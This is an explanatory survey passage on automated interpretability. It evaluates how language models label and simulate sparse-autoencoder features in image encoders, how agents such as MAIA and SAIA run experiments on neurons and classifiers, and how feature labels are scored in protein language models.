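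In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the text procedure. They turned the picture into text, then applied the procedure to SAE features.

### Sixteen captions per picture

Their procedure has five steps.

1. **Train an SAE on patches.** An image encoder (DINOv2, ViT or SigLIP) turns each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and an SAE with 12,288 features learns to reconstruct these lists. The pictures come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs, from 100 classes of ImageNet, or from Caltech101, a collection of pictures of single objects.
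2. **Caption the picture piece by piece.** They cut each picture into a 4 × 4 grid. A vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, describes the texture, shapes and colors in each of the 16 cells. A feature's activation on a cell is its average over the encoder patches there, converted to a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. **Explain.** They find the ten pictures that activate the feature most. The explainer, one of Google's Gemma models, receives the captions and activations for the 80 cells of five of them and writes a one-sentence label.
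4. **Simulate.** The same Gemma model receives the label and the captions of 160 new cells, from the other five strong pictures and five random ones. It predicts the activation on each cell.
5. **Correlate.** They compute the simulation score as for text, over all 160 cells.

One example is a feature from an SAE trained on the bird photographs. Among the cells shown to the explainer, a grassy field had an activation of 5, a curled green leaf and a blue sky with white clouds each had 6, and two close-ups of feathers each had 3. The explainer's label was about green vegetation. Using this label, the simulator predicted 9 for a cell of tall grass with a true activation of 5, and 0 for a cell of calm water with a true activation of 2. The simulation score was still 0.76, because correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions.

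The label does not explain why the sky activated the feature more than the grass did. The feature may respond to something broader than vegetation, or the sky cell may also have contained leaves that are missing from LLaVA's caption. The captions alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Scores and a survey of people

Chiaburu and colleagues tried three kinds of SAE. The "vanilla" kind has a penalty on total activation, like the SAEs described in the first section. TopK keeps only the strongest 20% of features on each patch. Matching pursuit picks features one at a time and stops after 100. They tried each kind with three encoders and three datasets, for 27 combinations in total. In each combination, they excluded features that were rarely active, then scored the 200 with the highest average activation. The table averages their published results over encoders and datasets.

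| Kind of SAE | Features active on a patch | Simulation score (range) | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 50% | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.35) | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.16) | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 (0.28 to 0.43) | 0.006 |

The kind of SAE affected the score more than the encoder or the dataset did. The best combination, matching pursuit with DINOv2 on ImageNet, scored 0.43. Gemma's size also affected the score. For the vanilla SAE with DINOv2 on birds, the average score over 100 features was 0.20 with the smallest model (2 billion parameters), 0.35 with the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.33 with the 26-billion-parameter model. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions among the cells, the 12-billion-parameter model's score fell to −0.01, so the captions carry information about where the features are active.

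Chiaburu and colleagues also asked people to do the task. The survey used two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw five pictures with the activations printed on the grid, on a simplified scale from 0 to 2, and wrote down what the feature seemed to respond to. They then rated every cell of ten new pictures. This took 25 minutes on average. The researchers kept the 16 of 21 participants who had given usable descriptions.

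On the same scale, Gemma scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, higher than the participants' averages of 0.51 and 0.63, although Gemma read captions and the participants saw the pictures. The feature was active in at least one cell in 14 of the 20 test pictures. Across these 14, the correlation between Gemma's score on a picture and the participants' average score was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The feature was inactive in the other six, and Gemma correctly predicted zero in every cell for four of them.

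The survey suggests that pictures that are hard for people tend to be hard for Gemma too. But it cannot show that features with higher simulation scores are easier for people to understand, because it covered only two features. Both also respond to everyday things that a captioner is likely to mention.

### What a caption leaves out

The explainer and the simulator receive only captions, not the images. If LLaVA omits a texture or a shape, neither model has information about which cells contain it, so a feature with a consistent visual pattern can still get a low score. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how much of a low score is due to the feature and how much to the captioner or to Gemma. They also found that the most frequent words in the labels were mostly generic.

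Captions can also make a score too high. Suppose LLaVA describes every blurred green background as grass, and a feature responds to blur. The explainer writes "grass", the simulator predicts high activations wherever a caption mentions grass, and the wrong label scores well. Oikarinen and Weng recommend different models for the explainer and the simulator, because a shared misunderstanding can raise the score. Chiaburu and colleagues used the same model for both, but even two different models would have shared LLaVA's mistakes, because both would have relied on its captions.

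In their test with pairs of photographs, Gu and colleagues found that a label loses more information when it is written from richer evidence. On 200 bird features, the judge was right 63.4% of the time with only the strongest example images and 62.9% of the time with a one-sentence label written from them. Adding images with low activation and reconstructions of the steered activity raised accuracy to 72.9% with the images but only to 67.1% with a label, because one sentence could not hold the extra detail. Chiaburu and colleagues convert each picture to text before it reaches the explainer, so their method probably loses more. They note that newer vision-language models could explain and simulate directly from the pictures.

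Captioning each cell separately also removes its surroundings. This may reduce contextual bias, as masks did in the previous section, since a caption of bare branches will not mention a bird in the next cell. But without context, a patch of brown texture could be bark, fur or soil. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026) argue in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* that masking removes too much context. They kept the masks but gave the explainer a question and answer about each picture. The share of labels that matched their own images better than any other label did, according to CLIP, rose from 15% to 45%. The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because their method produced only 602 labels based on images, against 1,391 for the older method, so each label had fewer other labels to beat.

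The size of the grid involves a similar trade-off. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so each cell in a 4 × 4 grid measures 56 × 56 pixels. A larger cell is easier to recognize but is more likely to contain several things, and its average activation doesn't show which of them the feature responds to. DINOv2 cuts each picture into 256 patches, 16 to a cell. If a feature for birds' eyes is active on only one of the 16, the cell's average is a sixteenth of the activation on that patch. A finer grid would locate the eye better, but the captioner would have to describe tiny fragments. An 8 × 8 grid would also need four times as many captions, 640 for the simulator instead of 160. Chiaburu and colleagues chose 4 × 4 as a compromise after several trials.

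Ranking features by their average activation over all cells also affected which ones were tested, because it favors features active over large areas, such as water, vegetation and sky. Features for small details may have very different scores.

### Why the measures disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared seven measures over the 27 combinations. Their main finding was that the usual measures for SAEs on images don't agree with one another or with the simulation score.

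| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| R² | How well the SAE reconstructs the encoder's activity |
| Density | The share of features active on a patch |
| Out-of-distribution score | How far the features' directions are from the nearest real patch activity |
| Coherence | How similar the two most similar directions in the SAE are |
| Connectivity | The share of feature pairs that are ever active in the same picture |
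| Monosemanticity score | How alike the pictures that activate a feature are |
| Simulation score | How well a model predicts the activations from the label |

Of the 21 pairs of measures, only the three pairs formed from density, coherence and the out-of-distribution score had correlations beyond ±0.6. The hypothesis in the paper's title is that networks represent properties people can understand as nearly perpendicular directions, with only a few active at a time. If so, sparser SAEs should have lower coherence, but in these results their coherence was higher.

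The measures describe different things, so there is little reason to expect them to agree. An SAE can reconstruct activity almost perfectly with features that no one can interpret, and R² was at least 0.89 in every combination. Coherence depends on only one of about 75 million pairs of directions, so a single duplicated feature makes it 1. Two features count as connected if they are active together in even one picture, and connectivity was 1.00 in 23 of the 27 combinations.

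The monosemanticity score comes closest to the question of whether a feature has a consistent pattern. Pach and colleagues designed it, and it needs no label. A second encoder measures how similar each pair of pictures is, and the score is the average similarity, with more weight on pairs that both activate the feature strongly:

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

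Here *a*ₙ is the feature's activation on picture *n*, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *s*ₙₘ is the similarity of pictures *n* and *m*. Pach and colleagues tested the score with 1,000 questions to 71 people, who chose which of two sets of pictures was more focused on a single thing. Their choices agreed with the score 79% of the time, ranging from 56% when the two sets had nearly equal scores to 94% when the scores were far apart. The monosemanticity score can differ from the simulation score. A feature for stripes that is active on a bird, a shirt and a fence would have a low monosemanticity score because the pictures look so different, even though "stripes" would be an excellent label. A feature whose pictures are all alike would have a high monosemanticity score even if its label were wrong.

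However, the numbers from Chiaburu and colleagues are weaker evidence of disagreement than they appear. Their formula for the monosemanticity score, which Pach and colleagues also printed, divides by the number of pairs of pictures instead of the total weight. With that formula, a feature that is fully active on 1% of the pictures and inactive on the rest cannot score above about 0.0001 (0.01²), even if those pictures are identical. Pach and colleagues reported scores of up to 1.00 for SAE features, so they must have calculated the weighted average given above. Chiaburu and colleagues found average scores between 0.0004 and 0.106, which fit the printed formula. Their score falls as density falls, from 0.040 for vanilla to 0.006 for matching pursuit, and seems largely to measure how active a feature is. Its lack of agreement with the simulation score (the published averages give a correlation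 of about −0.33) is therefore little evidence about the measure that Pach and colleagues tested on people.

The vanilla SAEs are also suspect. Half of their features are active on any given patch, so they are hardly sparse. Their coherence is the same on all three datasets, at 0.3146 with DINOv2 and 0.2111 with both ViT and SigLIP. Training on different pictures should have led to different directions, so the most similar pair probably kept the random values that training started with. Random directions are dissimilar to each other and far from any real activity, which would explain most of the three strong correlations. If the vanilla features are close to random, a simulation score of 0.26, their average, does not prove that an SAE has found anything. A score for an untrained SAE would have helped to settle this.

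The bird features of Gu and colleagues provide better evidence of disagreement between the measures. The researchers wrote four sets of labels, each from a different combination of images. The judge's accuracy ranged from 62.9% to 67.3% across the sets, but CLIP similarity stayed between 0.202 and 0.204, and mask overlap, which ranged from 0.232 to 0.248, did not rise and fall with accuracy.

### Matching features to human annotations

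In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues use people's existing annotations of photographs instead of captions or explainers. The annotations cover 312 attributes in CUB, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For each attribute, they look for the feature that best detects it. Their SAEs work on whole images, and a feature counts as active on an image if its activation is above zero.

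The measure of a match is F1, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The chess label "king in check" in the first section had a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so its F1 is 0.33. Since an SAE may split one attribute across several features, Klotz and colleagues also match each attribute to a group of up to three features. A group counts as active when any of its features is active. These groups matched the attributes better than single features did.

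A search that starts from an attribute always returns some feature, even if none is a good match. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a feature in CLIP that was active on Brazilian landmarks and the Brazilian flag, and searched DINOv2 for a counterpart. The feature they found was active on the same pictures, but the ImageNet pictures that activated it most were of lamps. An SAE with more features has more of these accidental matches, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

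They also test the matches with edited pictures. An image generator changes one attribute of a bird or removes one kind of object from a scene. If a bird's breast changes from solid to spotted, for example, the features matched to "spotted" should become active and those matched to "solid" should become inactive. Making pairs of original and edited pictures is laborious, and people rejected 36% of the object removals that had passed an automatic check. The final sets have 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes.

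Klotz and colleagues then compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations. The matching and editing scores were clearly lower for both controls. The average monosemanticity score hardly changed, but Pach and colleagues designed it for single features, not whole SAEs. The matching and editing scores did not always move together. As TopK SAEs on CUB grew larger, their features matched the attributes better but responded less reliably to the edits.

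The editing test shows whether a feature responds to a property, but not whether the network uses the feature. To test whether it does, Stevens and colleagues suppressed features inside the network. Suppressing features for a bird's markings changed the species a classifier predicted, and suppressing features for sand or grass changed how a segmentation system labeled those areas without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

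Human annotations also reveal errors in labels that seem plausible. The feature that best matched "sports ball" in one SAE was most active on four tennis pictures, one of which showed no ball. The features matched to "orange upperparts" were active on birds with orange underparts, so they detected the color but not its location. Some apparent errors were mistakes in the annotations. For example, one bird had a visibly striped breast that was not marked as striped.

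The method's main limitation is that it can only test for properties that someone has annotated. CUB's attributes describe birds, so the method could not have correctly matched either of the features in the survey by Chiaburu and colleagues, branches and water, although both appear in CUB photographs and people recognized them easily. The method matches at most three features to each of the 312 attributes, so it can match no more than 936 features in an SAE that has 4,096. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the unmatched features respond to backgrounds or simple visual properties that still matter to the network.

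## Agents and edited pictures that test an image label

Klotz and colleagues edited photographs to check whether features responded to attributes that people had already named. Edited pictures can also help to find the right label. Suppose every photograph that activates a feature shows both a tie and a chin. The labels "tie" and "chin" then fit the same photographs, so they get the same score on any test that checks only whether a label fits each photograph. Even if photographs of a tie without a chin exist, a small set will probably not include any. Contextual bias arises in this way, as in the earlier case where branches were confused with birds.

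Marking the active region helps when the two properties are in different places, but not when they are in the same place, like the color and shape of one object. A better explainer does not solve the problem either, because the photographs lack the necessary information. Researchers have to find or make a picture that has one property without the other.

### An edit that separates two labels

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, a news article from MIT's CSAIL laboratory, describes a neuron that activated most strongly on images of people in formal clothes and close-ups of chins and necks. The neuron could have been responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. Adding a bow tie to a picture of a face increased the neuron's activation.

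The table extends this example to four pictures. The activations are invented.

| Picture | "Tie" | "Chin" | "Person wearing a tie" | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man with an open collar | low | high | low | 1.1 |
| Same man, bow tie added | high | high | high | 6.0 |
| Dog | low | low | low | 0.3 |
| Same dog, bow tie added | high | low | low | 5.4 |

The man's chin is visible before and after the edit, so the label "chin" predicts no change in activation. The activation rises by 4.9, which rules out that label. Both "tie" and "person wearing a tie" predict this rise, but only "tie" predicts the increase of 5.1 when the dog gets a bow tie.

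This reasoning assumes that the edit changed nothing else. If the editing program also gave the man a white collar, the neuron might be responding to the collar. A third edit that adds a collar without a tie would test this.

### FIND: hidden functions with known answers

An interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments like these, using each result to choose the next input. Nobody knows the correct label for a real neuron, so it is hard to tell how well an agent works on one. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore built *FIND* (2023), a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions whose behavior they knew but the agent did not.

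About 1,000 of the functions work on numbers and another 1,000 on strings of letters. The rest imitate parts of a language model. Some rate how closely a word is related to a hidden concept, such as road transport, or to either of two concepts. Others return facts, such as the capital of a country. Some functions have a deliberate exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America.

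The agent receives a prompt that explains what kind of input the function takes. It runs the function on a few inputs, reads the outputs, forms a hypothesis and tests the hypothesis on new inputs. After repeating these steps, it writes a description of the function. For numerical functions, the description includes the limits of any interval where the function behaves differently. For functions on numbers or strings, the agent also writes code meant to reproduce the function. The best agent, which used GPT-4, ran about four rounds per function.

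Schwettmann and colleagues score the code by running it. To score a description, they have a judge model read it and pick which of three input-output pairs came from the hidden function. The judge answers ten of these questions per function, and guessing at random would get 33% right. GPT-4's code succeeded on 33% of the numerical functions and 23% of the string functions, while its descriptions of string functions scored 82% on the more lenient multiple-choice test.

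For concepts and facts, the researchers compared the agent with a single-pass explainer, which received a fixed set of ten examples, two related to the function and eight unrelated. A third method gave the agent these examples before it started its own experiments.

| Functions and model | Agent alone | Fixed examples | Examples, then agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts, GPT-4 | 56% | 89% | 89% |
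| Concepts, GPT-3.5 | 39% | 81% | 88% |
| Facts, GPT-4 | 78% | 74% | 92% |
| Facts, GPT-3.5 | 37% | 64% | 68% |

The agent alone did badly on concepts because it tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a function for arachnids. Once GPT-4 had good examples, running its own experiments raised its score on facts from 74% to 92% but did not improve its score on concepts. Experiments are therefore a poor substitute for top-activating examples but can be a useful addition to them.

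Even the best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often missed exceptions that affected only a small part of a function's range. The multiple-choice test also gives this mistake little weight. When a fact has an exception, only two of the ten questions concern the exception, so a description that omits it can still be enough to answer the other eight correctly.

### MAIA: an agent that makes its own pictures

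Many of the same researchers then built MAIA, an agent for studying image networks. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a set of tools it could call from short Python programs. MAIA usually works as follows.

1. It retrieves the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most, with the less active regions darkened.
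2. It lists hypotheses about what the neuron responds to.
3. It writes a program to test them. The program can generate new pictures from text or edit a picture, for instance by replacing a dog with a lion.
4. It reads the neuron's activation on each picture and sees which region was most active. It can also have a second copy of GPT-4V, which has no access to the earlier experiments, describe the active regions.
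5. It records the results, revises its hypotheses and runs more tests, or stops and writes a label.

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 neurons from each of three image networks. They compared its labels with those of MILAN, the earlier method that describes a fixed set of images. Eight human experts also labeled a quarter of the neurons, using MAIA's tools.

To score a neuron's three labels, GPT-4 writes seven prompts per label for pictures that should activate the neuron and seven for unrelated pictures, which gives 42 prompts. For each label, a separate copy of GPT-4 then picks from all 42 the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least. An image generator draws them, and the researchers measure the neuron's activation. Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete labels. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but its label is only "trains", the second copy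 may pick a dog prompt as unrelated, and the resulting picture will activate the neuron.

In ResNet-152, a standard classifier, pictures chosen to fit MAIA's labels produced an average activation of 3.50, compared with 2.99 for MILAN. The experts' labels averaged 4.15, though on fewer neurons. MAIA's advantage over MILAN came mainly from late layers. In the last group of layers, the averages were 7.10 for MAIA and 5.41 for MILAN, but in the first layer they were 7.28 and 7.23. Neurons in early layers tend to respond to simple patterns, which may be harder to isolate by asking an image generator for objects and scenes.

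MAIA also labeled 85 synthetic neurons, built from an object detector and a segmentation model so that the correct label was known. Some respond to a single thing, such as stripes. Others respond to either of two things, or to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. People who saw the correct label preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. The detector has to recognize whatever a synthetic neuron responds to, so these neurons cannot imitate a neuron that responds to edges, or to the spoke-like pattern that flowers and bicycle wheels share.

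In another experiment with MAIA, Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each always shown with a particular background such as snow or jungle, and tested it on pictures with the pairings changed. They then had MAIA examine the 50 most informative neurons in the last hidden layer and select those that responded to a breed regardless of background. MAIA often did this by generating pictures of all four breeds in different settings. It selected 22 neurons, and the researchers trained a new classifier on those.

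| Neurons used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 most informative | 77.9% |
| 22 of the 50 at random | 70.5% |
| 23 chosen by MILAN | 78.6% |
| 23 chosen by GPT-4V from fixed images | 69.0% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

The comparison with GPT-4V is the most informative because MAIA runs on the same model. Without the ability to make new pictures, GPT-4V chose no better than chance. MAIA's choices also improved the predictions of a new classifier, so the experiment shows more than a good match between labels and activations.

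MAIA's failures came partly from its tools. The editing program sometimes left an object in place when told to remove it, or changed too much of the picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues therefore instructed MAIA to ask for replacements instead of removals. MAIA also settled on hypotheses too early. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more than any real photograph had, then stopped testing and wrote an overly specific label based on that one picture. The second copy of GPT-4V was meant to reduce this confirmation bias, but Rott Shaham and colleagues concluded that people still needed to supervise the agent.

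### Later agents

Later work added a test of the agent's conclusion. SAIA, the agent in Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues' *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), looks for attributes that influence a whole classifier or detector, not a single neuron. When it reaches a conclusion, another copy of its language model writes prompts for pictures of the object with and without the suspected attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the results and starts a new round. For example, it first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears better in educational settings, but the new pictures showed that the scores depended on whether a child was interacting with the bear.

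Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted a dependency, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores to birds away from a beach. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' scores on generated pictures better than those of an agent like MAIA. That test closely resembles the one SAIA uses to check itself, so it favors SAIA. SAIA's advantage was smaller when GPT-4 compared the descriptions with the planted dependency and chose SAIA's about 60% of the time.

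The self-test helped most when a model required two attributes at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in 80% of these cases, and the MAIA-like agent found both in none. When either attribute was enough, SAIA found both in only 20% of cases, probably because it stopped after finding the first. These figures come from only five models of each kind. SAIA also did worse on dependencies that are unusual in real photographs, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to the language model's priors.

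More autonomy does not always lead to better labels. In a 2026 test on 27 text features, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that an agent scored 81.6%, no better than a single-pass explainer, which scored 83.8%. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found much the same when explaining parts of language models. Their agent made about 14 tool calls per part but did about as well as the same model reading a fixed set of experimental results once.

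Agents are also expensive. Parkhamchuk and Payne paid between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which would come to at least $39,000 for an SAE with 100,000 features. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) propose using agents only after selecting the few dozen features that a particular task needs. They recommend that a person check the labels, partly because a classifier may rely on a correctly labeled feature for the wrong reason.

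### Faces, tissue and satellite images

An approach that needs less compute keeps the single-pass explainer but chooses its examples more carefully. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing examples on computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck cancer tissue, and satellite images. They trained SAEs on whole-image activity, so the features have no location within an image. GPT-4.1 wrote the labels and also judged them, using up to 100 active and 100 inactive held-out images per feature. The score is an average F1, and random guessing scores about 50%.

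Showing more examples helped on all three datasets. Increasing the number from one to 24 raised the score from 48.2% to 60.9% on faces, from 64.3% to 68.1% on tissue and from 63.4% to 69.7% on satellite images. Examples from the top fifth of activations worked best on faces, while a wider range, roughly the top half, worked better on tissue and satellite images. The strongest examples were often unusual. For instance, a feature for pale staining may activate most strongly on an empty slide, which is pale but has no tissue for the explainer to describe.

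Putting the active and inactive images in two grids worked best for faces, which are aligned and easy to compare. Showing the images separately worked better for tissue and satellite images, which vary more.

Meissen and colleagues then varied the inactive images that the explainer saw for contrast. They tried none, random ones, and two kinds of nearest neighbor, which are real images chosen to resemble an active image with the feature removed. They also generated counterfactual pairs, meaning two pictures that should differ only in the property behind the feature. To make a pair, they take the encoder's activity **z** on an image and move it along the feature's direction **d**:

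$$\mathbf{z}^{*} = \mathbf{z} + \frac{a^{*}-a}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^{2}}\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here *a* is the current strength along the direction and *a*\* is the target. Using a high target and then a low one gives two versions of **z**, and an image generator turns each into a picture.

| Contrast | Faces | Tissue | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inactive images | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random inactive images | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
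| Nearest neighbor by features | 58.6% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbor by encoder activity | 59.7% | 63.4% | 61.8% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

Nearest neighbors did worse than random images in every case. Real images that differ in only one property are rare, whereas in chess, moving one piece gives a nearly identical position. The nearest available image probably differs in several ways or still shows the property.

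Counterfactual pairs worked best for faces but were worse than no contrast at all for tissue and satellite images. Meissen and colleagues explain that many properties of faces are local and additive, so a generator can remove glasses or a hat without changing the rest of the face. The two pictures then differ only in the labeled property. But open water or densely packed cells may fill the whole image, so removing them means replacing everything, and it is unclear what should take their place. If the generator replaces a lake with farmland, the pair differs in color, texture and field boundaries as well as water.

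This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by comparing local and global properties within one dataset. Counterfactual pairs did well on some global properties of faces, including "Nighttime outdoor lighting" (95%) and a warm color cast (89%). Both pictures in a pair are generated, so the explainer also loses the detail of real images, which may matter more for tissue than for faces. Even on faces, counterfactual pairs scored lower than random images (64.7% versus 66.9%) when the explainer was the open-weight model Qwen3-VL.

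The two methods often succeeded on different features. Of about 510 face features, 116 scored above 75% with both methods, 60 only with random images and 54 only with counterfactual pairs. The remaining 281 did not reach 75% with either. One counterfactual pair produced the poor label "Old Wooden Interior Background", which scored 43%. The published figures are consistent with a judge finding such a background in about a tenth of the active images and none of the inactive ones, so the label was far too narrow.

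To check the score, Meissen and colleagues used 14 face attributes with known names, such as glasses and beards, and found a direction for each. The correct names scored 88.2% on average, compared with 87.5% for labels from counterfactual pairs and 85.2% for labels from random images. Some of the labels from random images were clearly wrong, such as "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)" for dark hair.

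A wrong label can score well if it describes something that usually accompanies the right property. Suppose the feature matches its true property with an F1 of φ, and each property is present in a fraction *c* of the cases that have the other. Meissen and colleagues estimate that the wrong label will score about *c* × φ. With φ = 0.95 and *c* = 0.9, the estimate is 0.855, which a correct label could also score if its feature tracked the property less closely.

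This limits what the comparison can show about counterfactual pairs. Their main purpose is to separate properties that occur together, but the judge tests every label on ordinary images, where those properties still occur together. A method that avoids naming the wrong property therefore scores only slightly higher than one that doesn't. Testing the labels on edited images as well would measure the benefit better.

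## Protein language models: labels that predict activation on unseen proteins

Judging whether a label fits is much harder for a protein than for a photograph. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds, and researchers write it as a string of letters, one per amino acid. Few people could recognize an enzyme from several hundred letters, and a general-purpose language model may not do much better. Researchers therefore also give the language model facts that biologists have recorded about each protein. These facts make labeling practical, but they make the score harder to interpret, because a good prediction may depend more on them than on the label.

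### What the network reads and what biologists have recorded

A protein language model learns from strings of amino acids much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Each position in the chain, called a residue, is a token. ESM-2, a widely used model of this kind, is trained to predict hidden residues, about 15% of the total, from the others (*Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, 2026). The training uses no labels for what a protein does or how it folds, but the model's internal activity carries information about both, probably because evolution leaves traces in the sequences. For example, if two residues touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other, even when they are far apart in the string.

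Swiss-Prot is the part of the public protein database UniProt that curators have reviewed. Some of its annotations apply to particular residues, such as those that bind a zinc ion or carry out a chemical reaction. Others mark a domain, which is a longer stretch of the chain with its own structure or function. An entry also gives the protein's name, its family, the organism it comes from and a short description of what it does. The entries are incomplete, so a protein may have a property that its entry does not mention.

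### From 40 proteins to a label

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on all six layers of the smallest ESM-2 model. Each SAE turns a layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They rescaled the activations so that each feature's highest value on 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins was 1. They then picked 1,200 features at random and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and test the labels.

1. **Choose proteins.** They sort proteins by the feature's highest activation anywhere in the chain. They take ten proteins from the top tenth of the range, two from each lower tenth and ten on which the feature is inactive, or about 40 in total.
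2. **Explain.** Claude receives a table with each protein's Swiss-Prot entry, its highest activation, and the positions and letters of the most active residues. It writes a detailed description and a one-sentence summary.
3. **Predict.** Claude receives the description and the Swiss-Prot entries of a similar set of new proteins, without their activations. It predicts the highest activation in each protein, from 0 to 1.
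4. **Correlate.** They compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values.

The median correlation was 0.72. These are some of the published labels, shortened:

| Label | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Metal-binding residues in the Nudix box, a short motif in one group of enzymes | 0.98 |
| Water-repelling residues in the catalytic regions of N-acetyltransferases | 0.83 |
| Residues in the sugar-binding domains of glycosyltransferases, enzymes that transfer sugars | 0.80 |
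| Glycines in the repeats of collagen and in motifs that bind the molecule GTP | 0.76 |
| Binding loops of TonB-dependent transporters, which carry nutrients through bacterial outer membranes | 0.73 |
| Leucines and cysteines in leucine-rich repeats and metal-binding motifs | 0.70 |

The explainer received weakly active and inactive proteins as well as the most active ones, which should help it avoid the narrow labels that Paulo and colleagues found in text. However, Simon and Zou left out features for which they found fewer than 20 proteins with an activation of at least 0.7, so the median does not cover the rarest features.

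### What a correlation of 0.72 can show

The mix of test proteins affects how impressive this number is. Suppose the test set follows the sampling rule exactly, with 38 proteins, and each active protein has an activation in the middle of its range. A predictor that gives 1 to the ten strongest proteins and 0 to the rest gets a correlation of 0.75. One that gives 1 to all 28 active proteins and 0 to the ten inactive ones gets 0.71. A label can therefore reach the median score by identifying the right group of proteins, even if it contains no information about what makes activation vary within the group.

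The prediction is also a single number for the whole protein, so it does not test where in the chain the feature is active. Most of the labels in the table specify a location, and the score would hardly change if that location were wrong. For example, Simon and Zou found three features that respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. Each feature had an activation above 0.8 on the proteins that most strongly activated the other two. Swapping their labels might therefore barely change the scores, even though each label would then describe the wrong part of the protein. To detect the mistake, the judge would have to predict the activation at each residue, or test the label's claims one at a time, as later work on the structure-predicting network Boltz-1 does.

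The feature for TonB-dependent transporters detects their barrel-shaped domain, as annotated in Swiss-Prot, almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998. Yet the activations predicted from Claude's label have a correlation of only 0.73 with the actual activations. Both results can hold because F1 depends only on whether the feature is active in the right domains, whereas the correlation also depends on how active it is. A predictor that recognized every transporter but could not tell which ones activate the feature most would get about this correlation.

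Neither test establishes that the network uses the feature. Simon and Zou tested whether it does for three features that are active on every third residue in collagen, where glycine recurs at that interval. They took a short sequence with one glycine and hid the residue three positions later. Increasing the features' activation on the glycine alone made the model more likely to predict another glycine at the hidden position. Features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were changed. In a longer sequence, the effect of the three collagen features continued at intervals of three and faded by about the fifth hidden position.

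Claude's label for one of these features mentions collagen repeats and GTP-binding motifs. The steering experiment supports the part about repeats, though Claude's summary omits the interval of three that makes the effect so specific. The experiment covered only a few simple sequences, and the paper has no comparable test for the GTP-binding part of the label or for more complex biological patterns.

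### A motif that Swiss-Prot does not mark

Feature f/8386 is active on a hexapeptide beta helix, a spiral stretch of protein chain with a repeating six-residue pattern. Claude's predictions for this feature were less accurate than for the paper's other two illustrated examples. Simon and Zou suggest that this may be because Swiss-Prot has no annotation for the motif and because it occurs in proteins with very different functions.

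The explanation is plausible because the motif was harder for Claude to identify in proteins that activate f/8386. For a Nudix enzyme, Claude could find the motif's name in the new protein's entry. For f/8386, it had to recognize the spiral from the sequence, perhaps with help from annotations of the short strands that form it. The protein's name and function were little help, since proteins with the spiral do not share a function. The low score may therefore reflect the difficulty of finding the motif with this information, even if the feature responds to it consistently and the label describes it correctly. Giving the predictor each protein's three-dimensional structure would test this. If the score rose with the same label, the missing information would have been the problem.

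*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) compares features with more than 20 sources of annotations. It also aligns the structures of the proteins, which can reveal a shared shape that has no name in any database.

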